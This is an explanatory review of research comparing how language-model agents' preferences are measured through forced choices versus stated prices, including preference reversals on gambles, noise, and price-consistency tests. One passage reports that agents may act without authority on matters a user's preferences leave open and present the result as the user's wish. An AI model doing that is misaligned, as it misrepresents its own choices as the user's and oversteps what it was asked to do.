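# Eliciting AI agents' preferences through forced choices rather than stated valuations

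## Choosing an option and naming a price

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks such as booking a trip, haggling over a price or bidding in an auction. These tasks depend on preferences about which option to take and how much to give up for it. Since the 1930s, economists and psychologists have tried to find out people's preferences by asking them questions, which is called preference elicitation. Researchers now ask models the same kinds of questions. They ask the model either to pick an option or to give a number, and the two methods often produce conflicting results.

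Suppose an agent has to book a night in a Hong Kong hotel. Two rooms are available, identical except that one has a harbour view and the other a city view. Someone who wants to know the agent's preference can ask which room it would choose. They can also ask which it would choose if the harbour room cost HK$2,400 and the city room HK$2,000. Or they can ask for the most it would pay for each room.

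The first question is a *forced choice* if the agent must name one of the rooms and cannot abstain or declare a tie. In a *menu choice*, the agent picks one option from a list, usually of more than two and sometimes with prices attached. The question with prices is a menu choice with only two options. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 such pairs of priced hotel rooms and told them to answer only A or B. The third question asks for a *stated valuation*, a number for how much an option is worth, usually in money. That number should be the agent's *reservation price*. For a buyer, this is the highest price it would pay, also called its *willingness to pay* (WTP). For a seller, it is the lowest price it would take, or its *willingness to accept* (WTA). If the agent already held the harbour room and another guest wanted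 to buy the booking, the question would be about WTA.

Banning ties can hide how often a model has no firm preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral in this way, depending on the model. Under a forced choice, each of those answers would have been recorded as A or B and been indistinguishable from a firm preference.

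### What the answers contain

If the agent chooses the harbour room when both rooms cost the same, its choice gives *ordinal information* about which room it prefers. If it states maximum prices of HK$2,900 for the harbour room and HK$2,300 for the city room, the order is the same, but the prices also give *cardinal information*, because the agent has put the harbour room HK$600 higher.

A *utility function* assigns each room a number, with a higher number for the preferred room. Plain choices determine only the order of those numbers, so 2 and 1 represent a preference for the harbour room just as well as 900 and 3. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that preferences fix a utility function only up to monotonic transformation, meaning that any change to the numbers that keeps their order is allowed.

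Adding prices to the options can show roughly how much more an agent values one than another, if we also assume *quasi-linear utility*, under which a room at a price is worth the room's money value minus the price. Suppose the agent chooses the harbour room at HK$2,400 over the city room at HK$2,000. If H and C are the two rooms' values, then H − 2,400 is larger than C − 2,000, so the harbour view is worth more than HK$400 to the agent. If it switches to the city room when the harbour room costs HK$2,700, the view is worth less than HK$700. More questions narrow the range further. Asking the agent to state a price for each room would give the difference in two answers, if those answers could be believed. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) note some limits of the assumption in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, including that it leaves out binding budgets and any effect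 of wealth on what things are worth. For example, an agent with only HK$2,200 to spend books the city room however much it values the harbour view.

Two more conditions concern consistency. *Transitivity* involves at least three options, so suppose there is also a room on the courtyard. An agent that prefers the harbour to the city and the city to the courtyard must also prefer the harbour to the courtyard. If it prefers the courtyard instead, its preferences are circular, which Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe as a danger for whoever sent the agent. A trader can charge the agent a small fee to move from courtyard to city, another to move from city to harbour and a third to move back to the courtyard. The agent ends up in its original room with less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

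*Procedure invariance* means that different ways of asking reveal the same preference. An agent that chooses the harbour room over another room at the same price should also name a higher maximum price for it. If it chooses one room but names a higher price for the other, economists call this a *preference reversal*. Psychologists reported this pattern in people's choices between gambles in 1971.

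### Whose preference it is

The harbour question can measure three different things, and much of the literature is hard to compare because studies measure different ones.

A model's *own preferences* are those it shows by default, when the instructions don't settle the matter. Mazeika and colleagues showed models two short descriptions of the state of the world, from a set of 500 (such as receiving a pet parrot), and asked which the model would prefer. *Delegated preferences* are those a model infers for a person it serves. Ford and colleagues included with their hotel questions a sentence from an imagined guest, for example that keeping the nightly price low was the main priority. *Induced preferences* are values an experimenter assigns. In the auctions Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran in *Engineering Simplicity*, the prompt gave each bidder a value for the item, drawn at random from 0 to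 49 dollars. In the bargaining experiments of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), buyer and seller agents also received randomly drawn reservation prices.

A bid can be judged right or wrong only when the bidder's value has been assigned. Zhu and colleagues used *strategy-proof* auctions, in which truthful reporting is best whatever the other participants do. A bidder whose value is $30 should bid $30, and a bid of $25 is an error of five dollars. The prompt gave the value, so the bidder never had to work out what anything was worth. A model can therefore bid perfectly in such an auction without a sensible idea of what a harbour view is worth to a guest, or have a good idea of that and bid badly.

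Own and delegated preferences also differ, even within one model. Reusens and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices how much extra it would pay for access to the hotel's club, which included breakfast and evening cocktails. The figure was about HK$1,350 when the model had no information about the guest, HK$160 for a student travelling on a small budget, and HK$12,730 for a business traveller whose company paid for everything. None of these is the model's own price for the club. Even the first mixes the two kinds of preference, because the prompt told the model that it was deciding for a user but didn't describe that user, so the model presumably relied on its defaults.

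Such gaps are normal. A guest who asks for a low price has not said whether the harbour is worth another HK$50. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to distinguish questions that a user's stated preferences settle from those they leave open, so an agent may act without authority and present the result as the user's wish. Instructions also affect how much a model's default preferences influence its choices. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), models told to mirror a user did so faithfully, but on contested political questions, models told to use their own judgement about the user's interests tended to drift towards their default views. Findings about a model's default preferences may therefore be quite useful for predicting how a loosely instructed agent will behave, but of very little use for a closely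 instructed one.

When an agent acts on a person's preferences, that person can say whether it got them right. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) ran this check with human subjects, who conveyed their preferences to an AI agent either by describing them or by letting it see their choices. For about three-quarters of them, choices worked at least as well as statements. Most studies of models have no such person to ask. The guests in Ford and colleagues' study, for instance, were sentences the researchers wrote. For a model's own preferences, there is nobody to ask, since, as Buchanan and Foster put it, no choice is correct in the abstract when ends conflict.

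Consistency can still be tested. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow their tests from economists who value things no market sells, such as clean rivers. One test compares two policies, the larger of which delivers everything the smaller does and more. Whatever clean water is worth, the larger policy should not be worth less. They caution that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of household income, without weighing the policies at all, so its answers could be coherent and still wrong.

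Coherent answers in one setting may also fail to predict choices in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard preference tests and had them play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, though estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. They attribute this partly to the fact that an action reflects both what an agent values and how well it decides. For example, an agent may cooperate because it cares about its partner or because it has misjudged what the partner will do.

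### Noise and systematic effects

Ask an agent the same question twice and it may give two answers. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It computes a score for every possible next token and then draws one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. A setting called temperature governs how much chance enters. If the answers A and B have scores a and b, and τ is the temperature, then, leaving all other tokens aside,

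P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/τ)).

When the harbour room leads by one point, the agent chooses it in 73% of calls at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and almost always as the temperature nears zero. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of human choice, in which a person's choice depends on a fixed utility and a random shock.

A single answer is a sample, whichever method produced it. Repeating a forced choice gives a frequency and repeating a valuation gives an average, but both are imprecise when the sample is small. Alexander and Kling asked each question ten times and put the standard error of a share near one half at about 0.15, so choosing the harbour six times out of ten would be weak evidence of a preference for it.

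More calls cure this, but only this. Ford and colleagues split each numerical answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility function + persistent discrepancy + call noise.

Suppose the set of values that best fits all the agent's answers puts the harbour room at HK$2,700, while its replies to the maximum-price question average HK$2,900 over very many calls. The discrepancy is HK$200. A single reply of HK$3,100 contains another HK$200 of noise. Averaging a hundred calls cuts the typical noise to a tenth of its size but doesn't reduce the discrepancy, because it comes from the question.

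The same distinction applies to choices, where it is easier to miss. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that compare candidate answers, each picking A half the time. One picks at random on every call. The other always picks A under half of the possible wordings and always B under the rest. Repeating one prompt reveals the first model's inconsistency, but the second's appears only when the prompt is reworded. Lowering the temperature does not reduce this dependence on wording and can increase it. In one model they tested, Qwen3.6-27B, the chance that two calls with the same prompt would disagree fell from 35% to under 1% when the temperature went from 1 to 0, while the part of the disagreement due to wording grew nearly fivefold.

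A test of how wording affects answers needs a control in which the wording stays the same. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) included one in *BiAxisBias*, a study of stereotypes. Answers were unstable in 10.5% of cases across three rewordings and in 6.3% across three identical calls, so much of the instability across rewordings was due to chance.

Noise can make choices and prices appear to conflict when they don't. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about people, and it fits the hotel agent well. Suppose the agent takes the harbour room in 90% of calls. Its stated prices average HK$2,900 for the harbour room and HK$2,300 for the other, each with a standard deviation of HK$1,000. If the noise is normal and independent, the harbour room gets the higher price in only about 66% of pairs. The agent's preference is the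 same in both tasks and only the amount of noise differs, but the gap between 90% and 66% looks like a failure of procedure invariance. Under the paper's basic assumptions, stable preferences in a single respondent require only that the two percentages fall on the same side of 50%.

Some mismatches between choices and stated prices are very large. Alexander and Kling had Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, advise a household on a yearly tax for cleaner water. At an income of $75,000, it voted yes to a $3,000 tax in every call. When they raised the income to $100,000 and asked for the highest tax worth paying, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The choices look like the worse measure here, because an adviser that says yes to every price offered doesn't reveal how much it values the water. The model may have been biased towards the word "yes", which Alexander and Kling had not yet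 tested for. Buchanan and Foster give a reason to expect choices to be the better measure. In their investment choices, the models' ordering of the options stayed fairly stable, while the strength of preference changed with the layout of the menu.

We therefore need evidence on whether choices are generally more coherent than stated numbers, and on whether anyone needs to know the strength of a preference, which choices leave out. An agent booking one room for one guest needs only a ranking of the rooms. But if two agents both prefer the only harbour room, an auctioneer needs bids to tell which guest values it more.

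## Experiments that ask for both a choice and a price

Researchers can compare the two methods by asking the same respondent to choose between options and to put a price on each one. Psychologists and economists have done this with people for more than fifty years, mostly using gambles, and a recent experiment on language models follows their design closely.

### Gambles that people choose and price differently

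Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of gambles with nearly equal expected values (the average result over many plays). In each pair, the *P-bet* offered a high probability of winning a modest amount, and the *D-bet* (D for dollar) offered a lower probability of winning much more. One P-bet paid $4 with probability 0.99 and lost $1 otherwise, for an expected value of $3.95. The D-bet paired with it paid $16 with probability 0.33 and lost $2 otherwise, for an expected value of $3.94.

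In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and stated their minimum selling price (WTA). The students chose the P-bet in 51% of cases but gave it the higher price in only 12%. In 42.5% of cases, they chose the P-bet but priced the D-bet higher. They did the opposite in only 3%.

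Nobody played for money in that experiment, so the students had little reason to answer carefully. In another, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. The experimenters set prices using the *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure*, which economists still use. Each student named a selling price for a bet, and then a spin of the wheel produced a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise the student played the bet. The stated price determines whether a sale happens but not how much the seller gets, so the best strategy is to name what the bet is worth to you. The students still chose the P-bet but priced the D-bet higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%.

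Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to talk 11 of these students out of their answers. Suppose a student would rather play the P-bet but values it at $4 and the D-bet at $6. An experimenter can sell the student the D-bet for $6, take it back in exchange for the P-bet, and then buy the P-bet for $4. As with circular preferences, the experimenter can repeat the cycle, gaining $2 each time. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this money pump. The other two refused to change their answers, insisting that they reflected their true feelings.

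Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people answer this way because they price a bet by starting from the amount it can win and adjusting downwards for everything else, usually by too little. The $4 P-bet needs hardly any adjustment because it nearly always wins. The $16 D-bet has an expected value of about $4, so anyone who adjusts only to $8 prices it at about twice its expected value. In the first experiment, the prices of D-bets exceeded their expected values by $3.56 on average, while the prices of P-bets were close to theirs. When people choose between the bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the two probabilities directly.

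A further experiment, with 49 pairs, supported this account. The larger the D-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more people priced the D-bet higher, but the relative size of the prizes had almost no correlation with which bet they chose. Possible losses affected choices but not prices. The students in this experiment stated their WTP instead of their WTA, and the gap between the two kinds of reversal shrank. They chose the P-bet but priced the D-bet higher in 27% of cases, and did the opposite in 13%. People tend to ask more for a bet they own than they would pay for it, and here the difference was much larger for D-bets. How often reversals appear therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter asks for WTP or WTA.

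Economists were reluctant to accept the result. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggested that people do not optimise anything even in the simplest choices. Collins and James (2015) recount that the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method. Grether and Plott also observed that real incentives made reversals stronger, although later theoretical work casts doubt on the measure behind that observation.

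Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced the pattern mainly to a failure of procedure invariance, especially the overpricing of D-bets, and concluded that intransitive preferences could not adequately explain it. A person overprices a bet by asking $6 for it but choosing $5 in cash over it. Tversky and colleagues explained this by *scale compatibility*, the idea that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A prize and a price are both in dollars, while a probability first has to be converted into money, so the prize has more weight in pricing than in choosing. If this applied to an agent booking a hotel, a HK$300 dining credit might count for more when the agent prices a room than when it chooses one.

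### The same test on language models

In 2026, a researcher ran the gamble test on four models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of P-bets and D-bets. In some pairs the expected values were nearly equal, and in others one bet was modestly better. For each pair, the researcher used three separate calls to ask the model which gamble it preferred, its selling price for the P-bet and its selling price for the D-bet. The model had no memory of the other calls, so it couldn't adjust an answer to match an earlier one.

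The researcher added eight control pairs in which one gamble dominated the other, so there was no trade-off between probability and prize. The experiment combined 36 pairs with three questions, three ways of presenting the gambles, two reasoning settings and four models, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 25,920 calls. The reasoning settings, which control how much intermediate work a model does before it answers, were the lowest and highest that each provider offered.

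The main presentation, which gave probabilities as decimals, produced these results, averaged over the four models:

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| P-bet chosen, D-bet priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| D-bet chosen, P-bet priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |

Most of the disagreement therefore ran in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in people. The overall rates are also similar to theirs, which were about 46% with imaginary bets and 37% with real bets. However, the gambles were different, and the human figures compare each person's own answers.

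The models were rarely inconsistent on the control pairs. They could evidently compare two gambles and answer both kinds of question, so the problem arose when one gamble offered a better probability and the other a bigger prize. But the controls don't rule out noise, because an answer has to be very noisy to be wrong when one gamble is clearly better.

All four models were more consistent at the highest settings, with the largest improvement in Claude and the smallest in GPT-5.5. Reasoning may not be the whole cause, because the highest settings also produced about ten times as much visible text on average, although Gemini improved without writing more. The cause of the reversals is also unclear. Scale compatibility would predict them, but researchers have been publishing examples of preference reversal since 1971, and a model trained on them may simply reproduce the pattern. Testing gambles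 that look unlike the textbook ones would help distinguish these explanations.

The experiment shows that models can give conflicting answers, but the rates it found may not apply to an agent that buys things for somebody else. The questions were about the models' own preferences, and the prices were selling prices, which produced more lopsided reversals in people than buying prices did. An agent that bids for a hotel room has to name a buying price.

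### How much of the conflict is noise

The inconsistency rate needs some care because the models answered in separate calls. Let c be the share of calls in which a model chooses the P-bet. Let v be the share of price comparisons in which the P-bet gets the higher price, with a tie counting as half. Then

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers choosing the P-bet but pricing the D-bet higher, and the second covers choosing the D-bet but pricing the P-bet higher. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in 80% of calls. It prices the D-bet higher in 60% of comparisons, prices the P-bet higher in 30%, and prices them equally in 10%. Then c = 0.8 and, counting each tie as half, v = 0.35, so the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

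This formula pairs choices with prices at random, but even the most favourable pairing would leave some disagreement. Out of 100 choices, 80 favour the P-bet, but only 35 out of 100 price comparisons do. At least 45 choices of the P-bet must therefore be paired with a comparison that favours the D-bet. The inconsistency can't be lower than |c − v|, which is 0.45 here.

Suppose that c and v are both 0.8. The model favours the P-bet equally often in both tasks, so the unavoidable part is zero, but the formula still gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A headline rate of 32% could therefore come entirely from random variation between calls.

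In the model experiment, the unavoidable part fell from 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings to 27.1% at the highest. This accounts for only 7.1 of the 17.7 percentage points by which the total fell, so most of the improvement came from the part that random variation alone can produce. More reasoning seems to have done more to steady the answers than to make choices and prices agree.

Some of the unavoidable part is also due to chance, because there were only ten answers per question. If a model chose and priced at random, c and v would still differ by about 0.16 on average. But random gaps should favour the P-bet and the D-bet equally often, and these gaps did not. The two terms of the formula differ by exactly c − v, so the table shows that the P-bet did better in choices than in prices by an average of 29.4 points at the lowest settings and 20.1 at the highest.

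A lopsided gap still does not prove that the model's preferences changed between the tasks. Under the test of O'Donoghue and colleagues, if noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, stable preferences require only that c and v fall on the same side of one half.

The inconsistency rate can be rearranged to match this test:

inconsistency = ½ − 2(c − ½)(v − ½).

The product is negative only when c and v are on opposite sides of one half. Ignoring sampling error, only a rate above 50% therefore conflicts with stable preferences for a single pair of gambles, as the 59% rate in the worked example above does.

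Both averages in the model experiment are below 50%, but this doesn't show that the models' preferences are stable, since some pairs could be well above the average. At the lowest settings, the average is so close to 50% that stable preferences could produce it only if, in most pairs, either the choices or the price comparisons were split almost evenly.

Ties could produce such even splits. If a model works out that two gambles have the same expected value and gives them the same price, v is one half and the inconsistency rate is 50% whatever the model chooses. If it then always takes the safer gamble, the whole 50% counts as choosing the P-bet and pricing the D-bet higher. The model was indifferent and had to pick one, so it has not contradicted itself. Counting ties separately and checking each pair of gambles against the one-half rule would show how much real reversal remains. The rule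 suits models because it needs many answers from one respondent, and experimenters can rarely ask a person the same question a hundred times.

Human experiments usually pool answers from people who each answered only once or a few times, which makes the test harder to apply. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the P-bet and always choose it, but their prices are so noisy that they price it higher only 55% of the time. The other 40% prefer the D-bet, always choose it and always price it higher. The group as a whole then chooses the P-bet 60% of the time but prices it higher only 33% of the time. These figures are on opposite sides of one half, even though every person has stable preferences.

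O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choice and valuation percentages are consistent with stable preferences, under various assumptions about how preferences and noise vary across a group. They then reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people gave both choices and valuations. People favoured the safer option more in choices than in valuations in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. The usual test, which assumes that stable preferences make the two percentages equal, rejected stable preferences in 56% of the experiments in each set. When they allowed choices and valuations to have different amounts of noise, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% and 12% of the experiments under their strictest assumptions, and in 3% and zero under their loosest.

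Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment is borderline by this standard. Their students priced the P-bet higher in 12% of cases and chose it in 51%, which is hard to distinguish from one half. But they had other evidence against noise. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent. One would not expect this from people choosing at random between bets they liked equally. Lichtenstein and Slovic also fitted a simple model in which a student truly prefers the P-bet with probability p and makes mistakes at a fixed rate in each task. To match the data, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25.

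Failing to reject stable preferences doesn't confirm them, especially with tests based on group percentages, which have little power. The second set of experiments allowed a stronger test because it recorded both a choice and a valuation from each person. Assuming normally distributed preferences and noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, but they found no general direction. Choices were more cautious in about half the groups and valuations in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and valuations tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. There was no systematic difference when people compared two gambles with two outcomes each, the closest match to P-bets and D-bets.

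This makes the direction of the model result less certain than it looks. The models favoured P-bets more in choices than in prices. People do too in the plain comparisons, but the difference can disappear once the noise in each task is estimated. It may matter, though, that the people in the 84 groups stated a single number that would make two options equally good, whereas the models priced each gamble separately. Scale compatibility should have the most effect when gambles are priced separately.

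### When stated prices are steadier than choices

Context that should be irrelevant can also affect choices, and in people it sometimes affects choices more than it affects stated prices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, a paper in *Management Science*, presents 22 studies of these effects.

In Experiment 1A, 400 Americans considered two macarons delivered sooner or three delivered a week later. For some, the delivery dates were now and in one week, and for others they were in 51 and 52 weeks. The extra macaron requires a week's wait either way, so someone with consistent preferences should give the same answer for both sets of dates. Half the participants chose an option, and the share who preferred the later one rose from 43% with the near dates to 88% with the distant ones. The other half stated their willingness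 to pay for each option, and the researchers counted the option with the higher price as the preferred one. On this measure, the share rose only from 76% to 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Choices and prices agreed at 88% when the dates were distant and conflicted only when the dates were near. A researcher who had tested only one set of dates could have concluded either that the two methods always agree or that they disagree badly.

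Gambles gave a similar result. One ticket offered an 80% chance of winning $150 and a 20% chance of losing $10, and the other an even chance of winning $50 or nothing. When choosing which ticket to receive, 89% of people preferred the first, but only 55% kept it when they imagined owning both and chose which to give up. People priced the first ticket higher in 91% of cases when buying and 92% when selling. The pattern held in another experiment with smaller versions of the gambles, played for real money.

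A third group of studies added a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar but better one look more attractive. People compared a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away with a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. Adding a one-star restaurant, also 15 minutes away, raised the share choosing the four-star restaurant from 33% to 63%. The share willing to pay more for the four-star restaurant rose only from 2% to 6%, a difference that could easily have been chance.

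The researchers' explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, so they give less attention to the other options shown. This should happen only if at least one attribute of the options is closely related to market prices. They tested this with apartments that differed in length of commute and in size, which is a good guide to rent. A decoy raised the share choosing the larger apartment from 51% to 79%, but the share willing to pay more for it stayed at about 80%. When they replaced size with distance to a supermarket, which is a poor guide to rent, the decoy moved both measures by similar amounts, from 48% to 64% in choices and from 47% to 61% in WTP.

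Hotel rooms meet the condition because a harbour view strongly affects what hotels charge. If the finding carries over from people to models, an agent's stated prices could rank the harbour and city rooms more consistently than its choices do.

The finding concerns the order of the prices, not their level. In another of the studies, doubling the typical local rent raised the median willingness to pay for the larger apartment from $950 to $1,725. A stable ranking is therefore less useful to an auctioneer who needs the actual amount.

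The other limit is that a steady ranking may leave out something people care about. Without the decoy, a third of the participants chose the nearer restaurant, but only 2% would pay more to eat there. Perhaps they valued the shorter drive but thought of a dinner price as covering only the food. The researchers checked that WTP is more than a guess at the market price. For apartments, people's WTP was well below their estimates of the rent, but both measures favoured the larger apartment. Guessing at market prices is a bigger worry with language models, which have read a vast number of them. A model asked what a harbour room is worth could repeat the usual price, and its answers would be steady but give no information about a guest's preferences.

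### Pairwise verdicts and single scores

A similar comparison arises when language models judge other models' answers. A judge can pick the better of two answers or score each one separately. The score is a number, like a stated valuation, but it isn't in money.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2024), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, found that moderately sized open models, now several generations old, assessed texts better by picking the better of two than by scoring them. The same models often strongly favoured the text in one position, either first or second. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that pairwise verdicts were easier to sway than separate scores. Adding features that judges tend to like but that do not improve an answer's quality flipped the preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the answers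 separately.

These results fit the human studies only loosely, because a decoy is a separate option, whereas Tripathi and colleagues changed the answers themselves. The results still count against a general rule that models are more reliable when they compare than when they give numbers. Comparing two answers side by side may help a judge notice a small difference in quality, but it may also draw attention to a difference unrelated to quality.

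### Which answer to believe

Researchers can test a judge on pairs of answers where they already know which is better. They have no such check for an agent's own preferences, and a conflict between its choices and its prices does not show which is right. When Tversky and colleagues say that people overprice D-bets, they are treating choices as the standard. Someone who trusted the prices instead could conclude from the same data that people choose D-bets too rarely.

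O'Donoghue and colleagues discuss the view, held by some economists, that choices are the gold standard. This view has led those economists to distrust price lists, in which people choose between an option and a series of rising or falling amounts. People often answer a question differently in such a list than when it appears alone, even though both versions ask for a choice. In the data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, neither choices nor valuations were clearly less biased. Choices were about twice as variable, so valuations measure preferences more precisely if preferences are stable. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both.

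Asking an agent for both a choice and a price takes only a few more calls, and a disagreement between the two answers can matter before anyone knows which is correct. If the agent recommends the harbour room to its guest but would bid more for the city room, either the recommendation or the bid is wrong, and the mistake may harm the guest.

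## Tests of whether the prices models state agree with one another

An agent's stated prices can contradict one another as well as its choices. This matters because some software now treats such prices as measurements. Ford and colleagues describe systems that take a person's description of what they want, ask a language model for numerical judgements on that person's behalf, fit a utility function to the answers, and recommend the option that scores highest. This method makes sense only if a single utility function can roughly reproduce the answers.

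### Two questions about the same rooms

Ford and colleagues tested whether the prices models state agree with one another, using two kinds of question. An *item question* describes a guest and a room, without a price, and asks for the most the guest would pay. An *offer-pair question* shows two rooms with their list prices and asks how much the price of one would have to change for the guest to find the two offers equally good.

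Take a city room and a harbour room that the guest values at C and H dollars, with list prices c and h. Under quasi-linear utility, the most the guest would pay for a room is exactly its value, so the item questions should produce C and H. In the offer-pair question, let r be the change in the harbour room's price. The two offers are equally good when

H − (h + r) = C − c,

which gives

r = (H − h) − (C − c).

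So r is the harbour room's advantage at the listed prices. If r is positive, the harbour room is the better offer and could cost more, but if r is negative, it would have to be cheaper.

Two checks follow from this formula. One, which the paper calls P1, uses only offer-pair questions. Suppose the courtyard room beats the city room by $20 and the harbour room beats the courtyard room by $10. The harbour room must then beat the city room by $30, because adding the two differences cancels the courtyard room's value and price. In general, the difference found by comparing two offers directly should equal the sum of the differences along any path between them.

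The other check, P2, tests whether a direct comparison of two offers agrees with the answers to separate questions about each item. Suppose the model puts the guest's maximum at $200 for the city room and $260 for the harbour room, and the list prices are $150 and $180. The city room is worth $50 more than it costs and the harbour room $80 more, so the harbour room has an advantage of $30. If the model puts that advantage at −$10 when it compares the offers directly, the two results differ by $40, or about 24% of the mean list price of $165. The preference is also reversed, so booking software would choose the harbour room if it relied on the item questions and the city room if it relied on the direct comparison.

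Each check covers only a few answers at a time, so Ford and colleagues also measured how far all the answers about one guest typically were from the best-fitting utility function. The function could take any values, so a five-star room could be worth less than a one-star room as long as the answers agreed about it.

### What six models answered

The experiment covered flights, apartments and hotels. The flights differed in airline and travel time, and the apartments in size, commute, number of bedrooms and type of building. The hotel rooms had ratings of 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. For each domain, the researchers wrote short statements from three imagined customers. One flight customer mainly wanted a low fare, another a short trip, and the third a balance of the two.

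There were 240 offer-pair questions and 60 item questions. In July 2026, six models each answered all 300 questions 15 times, in separate calls, giving 27,000 answers. The researchers analysed each combination of domain and customer separately, which gave nine groups of answers per model.

To allow for noise between calls, the researchers simulated 2,000 sets of answers for each group, with the same amount of noise but no underlying disagreement, and checked how often the simulated error was as large as the real one. They used a stricter threshold because they tested nine groups at once. Every model failed overall. Five failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

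The table shows the errors that remained after fitting the best possible values, as a percentage of the mean list price. The last two columns give each model's results on the 48 P2 comparisons.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | P2 failed | P2 reversed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
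| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen was less consistent than its test results suggest. It failed in none of the three apartment groups, while Gemini failed in all three, even though Qwen's average error for apartments was larger ($65, compared with $48 for Gemini). Qwen's answers varied more from call to call, so the test could not rule out chance as the cause of its errors.

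The errors for hotels are far larger than the others, but this doesn't show that models are worse at pricing hotels. Ford and colleagues fitted 19 values to 38 questions for each flight customer, enough to accommodate many disagreements, but only three values to 23 questions for each hotel customer. The hotel prices also covered a much wider range. The researchers warn against treating the difference as a controlled comparison.

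P1 failures varied more between models, from 6.2% of comparisons for Qwen to 68.8% for Claude. In a smaller test, the researchers took four gradual changes, such as a larger floor area or a shorter flight, and split each into increasing numbers of steps. GPT-OSS's average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, and Claude's rose from 6% to 17%. All six models had larger errors with eight or sixteen steps than with two, though four changes are too few to give precise figures. Rounding may be part of the cause. If a model answers $20 for each of sixteen steps worth $15, the total is $80 too high. Software that prices a large difference by adding up many small ones could therefore get a total that is far off, even if each answer looks reasonable.

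### Wrong amounts and wrong directions

P2 failed in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, but the preference was reversed in only 2.1% to 12.5%. The stated amounts were therefore wrong far more often than the direction of the preference. If this holds more widely, an agent can often rely on stated prices to choose between two rooms, even when those prices would be useless as bids.

The two rates differ partly because of how the researchers defined them. P2 failed if the difference between the two estimates was too large to be chance. The researchers counted a reversal only if the estimates had opposite signs and each was clearly different from zero. A model could have leaned towards different rooms in the two tasks without meeting that standard.

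Reversals also depend on how close the offers are. Across the six models, the hotel mismatch was at least 25% of the price in 37 of 72 comparisons, even at the low end of its margin of error, but only one of the 72 was a reversal. The flight mismatches reached that size in just 6 of 108 comparisons, but there were 12 reversals. This is probably because any two hotel offers differed by at least $450 or by more than two stars, so even a large error rarely changed which offer ranked higher. People who book hotels usually choose between rooms that are much more alike, so an agent helping them could reverse preferences more often than these hotel figures suggest.

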